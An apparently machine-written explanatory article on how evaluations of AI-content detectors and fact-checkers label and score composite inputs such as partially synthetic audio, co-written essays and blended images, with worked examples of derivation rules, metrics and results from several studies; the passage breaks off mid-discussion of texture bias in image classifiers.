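# Labelling and scoring AI evaluations on composite inputs with conflicting parts

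## What is a composite input, and what goes wrong with a single label?

Detectors of AI-generated content are programs that estimate whether a text, image or recording came from a generative model. An evaluator tests a detector on items of known origin and counts how often it labels them correctly. This is simple when each item has a single origin, but many items have more than one, and then neither "real" nor "AI-generated" is obviously the correct label. For example, a photographer might use an AI tool to add a parked car to a picture of a street, or a student might ask a language model to polish an essay. Someone might also replace two words in a recording of a minister's thousand-word speech with output from a voice-cloning program.

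Each is a composite input, meaning an item assembled from parts that differ in the attribute being tested, such as origin, author or the presence of a watermark (a hidden signal that a generator embeds in its output). A part is a unit that receives its own label, such as a word, a sentence, a pixel region, a stretch of time or a layer of sound. The ground truth is the label that an evaluation treats as correct. The people who built the dataset usually assign it, and it can describe the item badly.

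The Content Authenticity Initiative is an industry group that builds tools for recording provenance, which is where a piece of content came from and how it changed along the way. Its *Glossary* uses "composed asset" for a file made from several "ingredients", a broader term than "composite input". One picture pasted onto another always makes a composed asset, but it makes a composite input only if the two pictures differ in the attribute under test. Suppose an editor joins two genuine recordings of the same person. The resulting file is uniform for a test of synthetic speech, since all of it is genuine, but composite for splicing detection, which *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes as deciding whether a track comes from one recording or several.

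### How the parts fit together

The parts of a composite input can sit side by side, as in a spliced photograph or a letter with one inserted sentence. Every pixel, word or second then belongs to exactly one part, with boundaries between the parts. In *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a large collection of recordings that mix genuine and synthetic speech. Their software replaced segments of genuine speech with synthetic segments of similar length in the same speaker's voice, and also did the reverse. They note that a small insertion can be enough for an attacker, because a synthetic "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

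Deletion is hard to label by marking which parts of a recording are fake. *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists it with insertion and replacement as a way of manipulating a recording. If an editor cuts the "not" out of a genuine sentence, every remaining second is genuine, but the speaker never said the resulting sentence. The only trace is the point where the remaining pieces join, which has no duration to label.

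Parts can also overlap in time, as when speech runs over background sound. *MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels speech and background separately, each as present or absent and, if present, as real or synthetic, which gives eight possible categories for a recording. A real voice over synthetic crowd noise can falsely place the speaker at a protest, and a cloned voice over café chatter can pass for an ordinary phone call. An investigator given only the label "synthetic" could not tell these two cases apart. Layering and splicing can also occur together. In the recordings that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed for *PC-Mix*, either layer may be synthetic for only some of the time, so each short frame has one label for the speech and another for the environmental sound.

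Other parts are blended, with no clean boundary. Suppose the student wrote "The results was very surprising for everyone" and the model returned "The results surprised everyone." Three of the four words are the student's own, but "surprised" is the model's reworking of the student's "surprising". Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, meet this problem when they record a text's genesis, the history of who or what produced each word. They need a third value, "mixed", alongside "human" and "AI" for cases such as a person's word that a model corrected.

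Edited and original material can blend in sound and pictures too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partially Edited Audio* that some neural editors pass the whole recording through a codec, a program that compresses and rebuilds sound, so even the words nobody meant to change are rebuilt. For images, dataset builders commonly mark an edit by drawing a mask, a map of which pixels count as altered, around an object. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* that many pixels inside such a mask are unchanged, while changes of light and colour spill outside it. No labelling scheme can settle these cases on technical grounds alone. Someone who needs to know which seconds preserve the original signal should want the whole re-encoded recording flagged, while someone who cares about altered wording should want only the changed word flagged.

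### Origin and truth

A correct label for origin does not show whether the content is true. A genuine video of a flood misleads when the caption names the wrong city, and a sentence about the boiling point of water can be accurate even if a language model wrote it. Zheng and colleagues state that their detector checks for synthetic sound, that it does not establish that a recording was made at the claimed time or place, and that deception with entirely genuine audio is outside its scope.

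The amount of alteration doesn't track the amount of deception either. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that a local edit can change what a photograph means while leaving most of its pixels intact. Zhang and colleagues give a spoken example in their survey of edited audio, where changing one word turns "I won the election" into "I stole the election". The survey also contrasts a podcast whose makers disclose that they corrected the delivery with a fraud call in which the caller has secretly changed the voice's identity. Both are partially edited audio, but they differ in disclosure, consent and what the listener was entitled to assume, and a detector can't determine any of these from the waveform.

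For text, *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes how an accusation goes beyond the evidence. The evidence is a statistical resemblance between an essay and machine output. The accuser infers from it that a machine produced the essay, then that a particular student used AI, and finally that the student broke a rule. Each step needs further evidence. For example, a student who used AI may have used a grammar tool that the course allows.

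### Where one binary label fails

Schnell also formalizes the problem. Let *Z* be the full history of how somebody produced a document, and let *X* be the finished text. In a dataset with the labels "human" and "AI", the label is *Y* = *g*(*Z*), where *g* is some rule for labelling histories. The detector receives only *X* and predicts *Y*. It can predict *Y* very well even if *g* has little to do with what the detector's user wants to know.

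Several plausible rules give the polished essay different labels. The essay is AI-generated if one surviving machine-written word is enough, but not if the label depends on who wrote the first draft or who supplied the argument. A rule based on the majority of the words requires counting how many the machine wrote, and the blended sentence above shows how uncertain that count can be. Error rates mean little until the evaluator picks a rule.

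Projects must also decide how much alteration counts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content under EU law, told its annotators to ignore standard edits, following the European Commission's guidelines. Those edits include minor cropping, colour correction and converting a black-and-white picture to colour. Shang and colleagues list colorization among the types of tampering in their image benchmark. The two projects may not mean exactly the same operation, but an AI-colorized family photograph could plausibly count as unaltered in one and tampered in the other.

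Two definitions from speech research can give the same recording conflicting labels. An editor might replace the word "lost" in a recording with "won", taken from another genuine recording of the same speaker. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a report on a detection contest, defines a manipulated region as an interval replaced with other audio, whether synthetic or genuine, so "won" is manipulated. The PartialSpoof rule of Zhang and colleagues reserves "spoofed" for segments and recordings that contain machine-generated speech, so the entire clip is bona fide, the field's term for genuine.

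Two detectors would get opposite scores on this clip. A program that looks for traces of speech synthesis finds none and passes the clip, which is correct under the PartialSpoof rule and a miss under the ADD 2023 rule. A program that looks for seams flags the clip, which is a false alarm under the PartialSpoof rule and correct under the ADD 2023 rule. Each program can work as its designers intended and still be marked wrong, because the label may record something other than what the program was built to detect.

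Finer categories partly solve this problem. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) separates full synthesis, where a model makes the whole image from a text prompt, from tampering, where AI edits one region and traces of the camera may survive elsewhere. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a media metadata vocabulary from the news industry's standards body, distinguishes media that generative AI created from media that a person edited with it. It also has separate entries for composites of captured elements, composites that include generated elements, and phone pictures that software merges from several frames.

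Another remedy is to replace the category with a number. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proposes that a text with 30% machine editing should be labelled 0.3, but acknowledges that changes to single words and clauses make this proportion imperfect. Such a label is an AI share, which is the fraction of an input, counted in a stated unit, that AI produced. It shows how much of the input AI produced, but not where those parts are or how important they are. For example, the minister's two replaced words give an AI share of 0.2%.

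A binary label can still be useful. A bank's voice-login system must accept or refuse a caller, and a platform that screens millions of clips needs a quick yes or no. For such uses, "does this contain any synthetic speech?" may be the right question. But the evaluator should report the derivation rule, which turns labels for the parts into a label for the whole. Without it, readers can't tell whether a missed clip reflects a detector error or a different definition of the label.

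### Detection and localization

Detection means deciding whether any part of an input has the attribute, and localization means finding which parts have it. Zhang and colleagues, whose PartialSpoof work calls for both, define a detection system as one that turns a waveform into a single score and a localization system as one that turns it into a score for each segment. For images, localization means judging each region, and *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) describes a way to train such a system from image-level labels, without masks.

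Localization is usually harder to label because the evaluator has to choose a unit. PartialSpoof has labels at six segment lengths, from 20 to 640 milliseconds, and a segment is labelled spoofed if any frame in it is generated. With 640-millisecond segments, 20 milliseconds of synthetic speech can therefore cause 620 milliseconds of genuine speech to be labelled spoofed.

He and colleagues observe that localization can be treated as detection repeated on small pieces only when the manipulated segments are themselves fake. In the "lost" and "won" clip, every segment is genuine when heard alone, so a detector can find the swap only by comparing the segment with its surroundings.

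### The basic measures

Suppose a ten-second recording, cut into 100 equal segments, contains 10 synthetic segments and 90 genuine ones. A detector flags 8 of the synthetic segments and 4 of the genuine ones, which gives 8 true positives, 4 false positives, 2 false negatives and 86 true negatives. It classifies 94 segments correctly, but a program that never flags anything would classify 90 correctly. Evaluators therefore measure the two kinds of error separately, or use measures that leave out the true negatives, which are easy to get right.

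| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Recall | correct flags ÷ all synthetic segments | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false flags ÷ all genuine segments | 4/90 = 0.04 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | correct flags ÷ segments that are flagged, synthetic or both | 8/14 = 0.57 |

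These figures measure localization. Detection treats the whole recording as one item, and under an "any synthetic part" rule the detector labels this recording correctly. It would have done so even if it had flagged only the 4 genuine segments and missed all 10 synthetic ones, so success at detection is no evidence that a system has found the edit.

The values in the table also depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each segment a score and flag those above the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic segment scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and if the synthetic segment scores higher in 855 of them, with no ties, the AUROC is 0.95. Random scores would give 0.5.

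The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. Suppose the detector, with a lower threshold, flags 9 of the 10 synthetic segments and 9 of the 90 genuine ones. It now misses 10% of the synthetic segments and falsely flags 10% of the genuine ones, so its EER is 10% even though half of its 18 flags are wrong.

A measure's name is not a reliable guide to its formula. In their survey, He and colleagues report a version of IoU from audio research that also rewards true negatives. It divides the number of correct verdicts by that number plus twice the number of errors. In the original example it gives 94/106, or 0.89, where the standard formula gives 0.57. They say a system counts as good if it scores above one third, but a program that flags nothing would pass with 90/110, or 0.82. The survey also gives the formula for recall as the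 formula for precision.

Precision also changes with the mix of items, even when the detector stays the same. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, a precision of about 16%. If half of the 10,000 are AI-generated, the precision is 95%. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to a class in which few students used AI.

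## How can a label for the whole be derived from its parts?

Suppose a student hands in a 400-word essay in which 120 words came from a language model. The essay has 20 sentences of 20 words each. The student wrote the first 16 and asked the model to write the last four. The student also asked it to polish four earlier sentences, and it replaced 12 consecutive words in each of sentences 3 and 8, and 8 consecutive words in each of sentences 5 and 12. A log of the session records the source of every word, but whether the essay is "AI-generated" still depends on the derivation rule.

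### Five rules for one essay

Let *y* be 1 for a part that came from AI and 0 for any other part. If the parts are words, the AI share *a* is the average of the 400 values of *y*, which is 120/400 = 0.30. The evaluator labels something AI if its AI share is at least the threshold τ.

| Derivation rule | Definition | Label for the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Any part | AI if at least one *y* is 1 | AI |
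| Threshold, τ = 0.25 | AI if *a* ≥ 0.25 | AI |
| Threshold, τ = 0.5 | AI if *a* ≥ 0.5 | Human |
| Share | *a* itself | 0.30 |
| Vector | one label for each part | 400 labels, 120 of them AI |
| Process category | a description of the history | "human-written, then machine-polished and machine-extended" |

Four of the sentences are mixed, so labelling every sentence requires another derivation rule. One rule in use is a majority vote. *SenFlow* (2026) describes a detector, SeqXGPT, that predicts a label for each word and then gives the sentence the label that most of its words have. Under this rule, six of the student's sentences (3, 8 and 17 to 20) are AI, which is 30% of the essay's sentences. If one AI word is enough, eight sentences are AI (40%), and if every word must be AI, only four are (20%). The share of AI sentences therefore depends on the rule, even though the origin of every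 word is known.

The label can also depend on how the AI words are spread across sentences. Suppose the model had instead replaced six words in each of the 20 sentences. The share of AI words would still be 0.30, but no sentence would have an AI majority. An evaluator who labelled each sentence by majority and then applied the any-part rule would label this essay human and the original one AI.

An evaluator can calculate all of these answers from word labels, except the process category. If the model had drafted all 400 words and the student had then rewritten 280 of them, the share would again be 0.30 and the AI words could be in the same positions, but the category would be "machine-written, then human-edited". To tell the two essays apart, the evaluator needs to know the order of events, which the finished text doesn't contain.

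### Bags and instances

Machine learning has a general theory of such rules. In multiple-instance learning, each training label applies to a group of items, called a bag, and the individual items, called instances, have no visible labels. An essay can be treated as a bag of words or sentences. In *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, Foulds and Frank (2010) collected the assumptions researchers had made about how instances determine a bag's label, and complained that many papers never state which one they use.

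The "standard assumption" is the any-part rule, under which the whole is positive if at least one part is positive. Foulds and Frank illustrate it with a jailer's keychain, which is useful if at least one of its keys opens the door. The rule came from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. Foulds and Frank point out that the rule is asymmetric. If the student's essay has at least one AI word and one human word, it gets whichever label was chosen as positive.

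Other versions of the puzzle have several kinds of lock, or locks that use up their keys, so the keychain must hold a minimum number of each kind of key. These minimums are counts, whereas τ is a proportion. A rule of "at least 100 AI words" would flag the student's essay, but also a 50,000-word book with 100 AI words (0.2%).

The threshold rule is closer to what the field calls the collective assumption. In the version that Foulds and Frank describe, every instance contributes equally, and the bag's probability of being positive is the average of its instances' probabilities. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018) distinguishes positive from negative collections by the percentage of their instances that are positive, rather than by whether any are. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) uses the term more loosely, for any case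 where it takes more than one instance to determine the label, such as a traffic jam, which takes many cars. It also covers regression, where the bag's label is a number, as when an evaluator reports the AI share itself.

A weighted version lets some instances count for more. Suppose a teacher cares most about the conclusion, the last two sentences of the essay, and gives each of its 40 words a weight of 5. The model wrote all 40. The weighted AI share is then (80 + 40 × 5) / (360 + 40 × 5) = 280/560 = 0.5, so the essay's label at τ = 0.5 changes from human to AI. Weights could also handle the recording in which one synthetic "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, but someone would have to justify the weights chosen.

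The choice of rule also affects how errors on the parts carry over to the whole. Carbonneau and colleagues give the extreme case for the any-part rule. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag is right about 99% of the negative instances but wrong about every negative bag. In a 400-word essay with no AI text, that rate means four wrongly flagged words, which is enough to mislabel the essay. This is the reverse of the ten-second recording, where a detector could be right about the whole and wrong about the parts.

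In multiple-instance learning, the instance labels are normally hidden, and the rule for combining them is a guess about how they determine the label of the whole. An evaluator who built a composite input already knows the labels of its parts and chooses the rule based on what the test should measure.

### Genesis, segmentation and labelling

Dycke and colleagues turn this decision into a formal framework for text. They start from the genesis, which can be human, AI or mixed, and also record the prompt behind each token (a word or a piece of one) that a model produced or changed. They treat the genesis as an objective property of the text. Each definition of "AI-generated text", which they call a notion, adds a choice of segmentation function *B*, which cuts the document into spans, and labelling function *M*, which labels each span human or AI.

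For the notions that depend only on who produced the words, *M* usually calculates the fraction of a span's tokens that have the value AI and returns "AI" if it is at least τ. As written, the formula counts mixed tokens in the denominator but not the numerator, so it treats them as human. If 30 of the 120 AI words in the student's essay had been logged as mixed, the AI share would fall from 0.30 to 0.225, and the essay would no longer be labelled "AI" at τ = 0.25.

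The document-level notion treats the entire text as one span, and the sentence-level notion treats each sentence as its own span. With τ = 0.5, the first labels the essay human and the second labels six of its 20 sentences AI, as worked out earlier.

The boundary-level notion fixes β, the number of switches between human and AI passages, and picks the labelling with exactly β switches that disagrees with the genesis on the fewest tokens. The student's essay has nine switches, two around each of the four polished stretches and one before sentence 17. With β = 1, the best labelling marks only the last 80 words as AI and treats the other 40 AI words as human. With β = 5, it also marks the two 12-word stretches, for a total of 104 words. It marks all 120 AI words only with β = 9.

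The remaining notions depend on more than the origin of the words. Under the intent-based notion, an AI sentence counts as AI only if its prompt broke a policy. If the policy allows polishing, sentences 3 and 8 are acceptable and sentences 17 to 20 are flagged. Under the content-based notion, a policy applies to what the sentence contains, regardless of the prompt. Suppose the policy forbids AI sentences that state a key idea, sentence 3 states the essay's main claim, and sentence 17 is only a transition. Then sentences 3, 18, 19 and 20 are flagged. Both notions result in four flagged sentences, but they differ on sentences 3 and 17.

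The membership-based notion compares the text with a reference collection of human writing and doesn't use the text's genesis. It labels a stretch as human if all its short word sequences occur in the collection, and as AI otherwise. The details given so far about the student's essay don't determine this label, because it depends on the collection. Dycke and colleagues propose a variant that uses only earlier writing by the same author, which makes the task a form of authorship identification.

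They tie each notion to a use. The document-level notion suits a platform that hunts for networks of propaganda bots, where no AI text is welcome and it is reasonable to assume that a person or a machine produced each text in one go. The intent-based notion suits a teacher who allows polishing but not ghostwriting, and the content-based notion suits an editor who wants to know whether a model wrote a paper's literature survey. They suggest the membership-based notion for a lawyer who checks contract passages against a corpus of legal documents. The student's essay doesn't fit the first use because it doesn't have a single origin.

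### Origin or resemblance?

The intent, content, sentence, boundary and document notions all define AI text by its origin, while membership defines it by resemblance to human writing. The case for using origin is that most rules about AI use govern conduct. If a course forbids students to have a model write their conclusions, the teacher needs to know who wrote the conclusion, not whether it reads like human writing. Origin is also a fact that can be checked in a log, whereas resemblance changes with the reference collection.

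The case for labelling by resemblance starts from the fact that models can produce genuinely human text, since they repeat passages from their training data and use common stock phrases. Suppose one applicant types "Thank you for your time and consideration" and another gets the same sentence from a model. The two sentences have different origin labels, but a detector that sees only the sentence must give both the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. With a resemblance label, it can be right about both. On this view, an origin label can depend on information that is not in the text.

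That seems a good argument about what detectors can do, but a weaker one about what they should be used for. A resemblance label can't show that anybody used AI, and it can count against people whose writing is unusual. For example, the version that Dycke and colleagues tested matches pairs of adjacent words against 95 human-only texts, so an unusual pair that a person wrote in a co-written essay is labelled AI if none of those texts contains it. The 95 texts are always labelled human, because they make up the reference collection. A fairer test would need a much larger collection that excludes the texts being tested.

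### The AITDNA dataset

Most datasets can't be used to compare notions, because their makers built them with one notion in mind and did not record how people and models worked together. So Dycke and colleagues collected their own, AITDNA, from 99 writers. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and had four writing tasks. Participants wrote the first text alone and the other three with a model, aiming for 350 to 450 words. They argued a position, wrote something creative or explained a topic. Two of the eight sessions used scientific versions of these tasks. The editing software let participants ask one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to continue the text or revise a selected passage, and they could accept or reject the result. It logged every edit, prompt and response.

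The sessions produced 452 texts. The researchers discarded those with more than 60 characters pasted from outside, since the pasted material could have been unrecorded AI output, which left 362. About 74% of these are co-written. On average, 51% of a text's tokens are AI-generated, and the text switches between human and AI 23 times. BD, a dataset built for boundary detection, averages fewer than three switches per text. The study sets β = 5 for the boundary-level notion, which is also far below 23, so those labels don't reflect much of the mixing recorded in the log.

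The researchers then ran ten detectors on AITDNA, setting τ = 0.5 for the notions that include τ. GPTZero and Pangram are commercial, and the other eight are open.

| Notion | Median F1 | Median FPR | GPTZero F1 / FPR | Pangram F1 / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.908 / 0.115 | 0.932 / 0.155 |
| Sentence | 0.688 | 0.998 | 0.869 / 0.181 | 0.850 / 0.335 |
| Boundary | 0.610 | 1.000 | not tested | not tested |
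| Membership | 0.594 | 0.988 | 0.726 / 0.371 | 0.743 / 0.419 |
| Content | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.448 / 0.500 | 0.436 / 0.561 |
| Intent | 0.447 | 0.779 | 0.255 / 0.543 | 0.250 / 0.601 |

The FPR column casts doubt on Dycke and colleagues' reading of the F1 column as a ranking of difficulty, with whole documents the easiest. A median FPR of 0.993 means that the typical detector flagged nearly every human document. Its F1 of 0.743 is what a program would get by labelling every document AI in a test set where 59% of the documents are AI. If a fraction *p* of the items are AI, labelling everything AI gives a precision of *p*, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For detectors that flag almost everything, a lower F1 on sentences may only mean that AI sentences are less common than AI documents.

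The commercial detectors give better evidence that smaller units are harder to classify, because their false positive rates rise as well, from 0.115 to 0.181 for GPTZero and from 0.155 to 0.335 for Pangram. Some of the gap may still come from the scoring, because GPTZero gives no verdict on some sentences, such as very short ones, and the study counts each of these as an error.

A detector can have a very high FPR even when its scores are informative. Log Rank, which scores a text by how highly a language model ranks each of its words, had a document-level FPR of 0.986. Its AUROC was 0.825, so its scores separated the two groups fairly well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place for this kind of text.

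The intent and content results are the most relevant to schools and journals, and they are poor. GPTZero's false positive rate rises from 0.181 on sentences to 0.543 under the intent-based notion, probably because polished sentences now count as human but the detector still flags the model's wording. Better recognition of AI wording would not fix this, because the label depends on a prompt that the detector isn't given. The labels are also partly automatic, since GPT-5.4-nano was used to identify which sentences broke each policy. Two of the researchers checked 70 AI sentences by hand, and the model's decisions had an F1 between 0.89 and 0.93 against theirs.

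GPTZero and Pangram can return "mixed", and the study converted every such verdict to AI, even though it counts mixed tokens on the human side when it calculates the labels. The student's essay has an AI share of 0.30, so its label is human at τ = 0.5. A correct "mixed" verdict on that essay would therefore count as a false positive. Because the set contains so many co-written texts, some of the commercial detectors' false positives could be of this kind.

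The sample is also small, and people wrote under time pressure in an unfamiliar editor, without the back-and-forth of an ordinary chatbot. To check the effect of size, Dycke and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of AITDNA's size from CoAuthor, an older and larger co-writing dataset. Across eight detectors and two measures, all but one of the results on the full dataset fell within two standard deviations of the subset average. This suggests that the small number of texts is not a serious problem, but the check can't show whether people write the same way outside the study.

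### What the threshold does to the score

Dycke and colleagues also looked for the value of τ that existing document-level datasets imply. In Mixset, and in the part of DetectRL where a model polishes human text, every polished document is labelled AI. But when the researchers aligned the polished versions with the originals, they found that some polished versions contained no AI tokens. They conclude that τ is effectively 0 in both datasets.

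This is even stricter than the any-part rule, which for a 400-word text corresponds to a τ of 1/400, or 0.0025. With τ = 0, a document is labelled AI even if the model changed nothing, because a share of 0 satisfies *a* ≥ 0. These datasets therefore count a miss when a detector labels an unchanged document human, although it judged every word correctly.

To measure how much τ matters, the researchers recalculated the F1 of one detector, Likelihood, on six datasets for values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9. Changing τ changes only the labels, not the texts or the scores the detector gives them. The researchers consider 0.1 to 0.5 the plausible range for most policies. Within that range, F1 varied least on AITDNA, by 0.07, and most on SenDetEx, a dataset of human documents with inserted AI sentences, by 0.8.

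The difference comes from how the AI shares are distributed. Most texts in SenDetEx have less than 40% AI tokens, so raising τ to 0.5 relabels most of the AI documents as human. F1 is very sensitive to the share of documents labelled AI. A program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 when that share is 90% and 0.18 when it is 10%. FPR also fell as τ rose, because few documents count as human when τ is low, so a few false alarms produce a high rate.

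A change of 0.8 is larger than most differences between detectors, so F1 scores from two datasets can't be compared unless both used the same τ. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because the same τ produces a different mixture of human and AI labels in each dataset. The sweep covers only one detector. Other detectors' scores might change by different amounts, but the relabelling would affect them all.

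### Wholes that the parts do not determine

The AI share is defined as an average over words, so the word labels determine it. Some attributes can apply to the whole but not to any single part. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) gives the example of "beach", which can describe a picture but not one segment of it. Foulds and Frank show that a rule can still derive this label if the segments have other labels, by defining a beach as a picture with at least one segment of sand and at least one of water.

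A truth label for the whole is harder to derive from its parts. Suppose two accounts consist of the same true statements, but only one is true as a whole. Their parts have identical labels, so any rule that uses only those labels must give both accounts the same label and will be wrong about one of them.

This affects a common way of checking long answers from language models. FActScore splits a text into short factual claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that the source supports, which is the share rule applied to truth. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines factual precision this way. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) point out that this method assumes a combination of factual claims is itself factual. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure.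 The model gave the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970, as if they belonged to one person. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography scores 100%.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a larger test by changing the order of events. In their example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, the same events suggest that it provoked the violence. For their benchmark, MontageLie, they took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o mini split each one into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write them up as a coherent account in the new order. Annotators checked 200 of these false accounts and found that at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98%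 kept the core events.

An evaluator then had to score the true summary higher than the false ones. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini checking the facts, had an AUROC of 50.45%, about the same as guessing. The same model reached 64.23% when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result among the existing methods. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 64.23% is weak evidence of how well current models would judge a whole account. A better model is less likely to fix FActScore's failure, because even perfect fact-checking would label nearly every claim in the true and false summaries "true".

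An obvious fix is to label the relations between parts as well. Chiang and Lee group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, and require a single Wikipedia page to support the whole group. A biography that blended three men named John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on their measure. The MontageLie paper proposes DoveScore, which multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. Suppose an account has eight events and two timeless facts, all correct, but half of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 1, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, where 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of events and facts. On the MontageLie benchmark, DoveScore reached only 65.25%, barely above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, so order was hard to check even with a measure designed for it.

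It is also unclear whether anyone could list all the relations that matter. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that methods of this kind still represent an answer as a list of facts with one extra signal. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no criterion for when splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth. They add that a claim can follow soundly from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states.

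Labels on the parts also miss omissions. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on misinformation, points out that an account can deceive readers by what it leaves out. A company report might list four successful trials of a drug and leave out a fifth in which patients died. Every sentence in the report could be true and in the right order, but the omitted trial would have no label because it is not one of the parts.

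## Do people agree on how to label mixed material?

Someone who builds a composite input can label its parts from what they put into it, but people who see or hear only the finished item may describe it differently. The builder's labels can still be the right ground truth for a test of origin, since a synthetic word is synthetic even if no listener notices it. They are a worse guide to what people perceive, or to whether a program's output matches what people perceive.

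### Blended images

A training technique called mixup lets researchers compare the exact proportions in which an image was mixed with the proportions people see in it. Mixup creates each new training image by taking a weighted average of two existing ones, pixel by pixel. If λ is the weight of the first image, each pixel of the blend is λ times the first image's pixel plus (1 − λ) times the second's. The label uses the same weights, so an even blend of a bird and a cat is labelled "0.5 bird, 0.5 cat". This is a soft label, which spreads a total of 1 over several classes. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, tested whether people would give the blends the same labels.

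One study used low-resolution photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. In one experiment, 70 people looked at 11 blends of the same two photographs and chose the one that seemed most like an even mixture. On average they chose the true midpoint of 0.5, but many individuals did not. For 101 of the 249 pairs, the perceived midpoint was at least 0.15 away from 0.5 in at least one version of the task. Only 9 pairs were that far off in every version, so some of this deviation is probably noise. When people saw the same pair again, their choice typically moved by 0.1.

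In a second experiment, 81 people saw 2,070 blends, were told which two classes each contained, and estimated the proportions. Plotted against the actual proportions, the median estimate followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, though it was about right for even blends. Estimates for single pictures could be far off, and people judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. They were also less confident about even blends (averaging 0.63 on a 0-to-1 scale) than about blends with a 90% share of one image (0.79).

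Both experiments named the two classes, so nobody could answer that a blend looked like something else. In a small follow-up without this hint, eight people labelled 100 blends, two per picture, and could choose from all ten classes. They gave the class they thought others would find most probable, with a percentage, and could add a second class and rule out others. Collins and colleagues turned the answers into soft labels and found that 38.3% of the weight fell on classes in neither source image.

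That figure is rough because there were so few raters and the conversion gives some weight to classes that a person didn't rule out. Blurry photographs are also easy to mistake for something else. But the figure does show that a label can describe the pixels correctly and still be a poor match for what people see.

### Images with conflicting cues

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 1,280 of these images to compare people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier. The researchers made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, using objects and textures from 16 categories. Participants saw each image for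 0.3 seconds and then clicked on a category. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong, and accepted either the shape's or the texture's category as correct.

The score is called shape bias. If *n*ₛ is the number of answers that name the shape and *n*ₜ the number that name the texture, then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%. A typical network labelled the cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

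The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that names neither cue. Suppose one model sees 1,000 images and names the shape 90 times and the texture 10 times, for a shape bias of 90/100, or 90%. A second model names the shape 600 times and the texture 400 times, for a shape bias of 60%. The first model looks more sensitive to shape, although it named the shape in 9% of the images and the second did so in 60%. Geirhos and colleagues separately charted how often the answers matched either cue, and noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks.

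*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula can leave out most of the answers CNNs give. When CNNs could choose from their full list of labels, they named the shape of these images 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so three quarters of their answers matched neither. When the researchers restricted the same models to the benchmark's own categories on the same images, the rates rose to 20% and 30%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 4/25, or 16%, with the full list and 20/50, or 40%, with the short one.

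Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Someone who answers "cat" may therefore have failed to notice an elephant rather than preferred the cat to it.

In September 2025, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues had raised other objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. It also brings colour and fragments of outline. And the participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. An older experiment supports the point about backgrounds. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*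 (2022) describes replacing the background with white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned.

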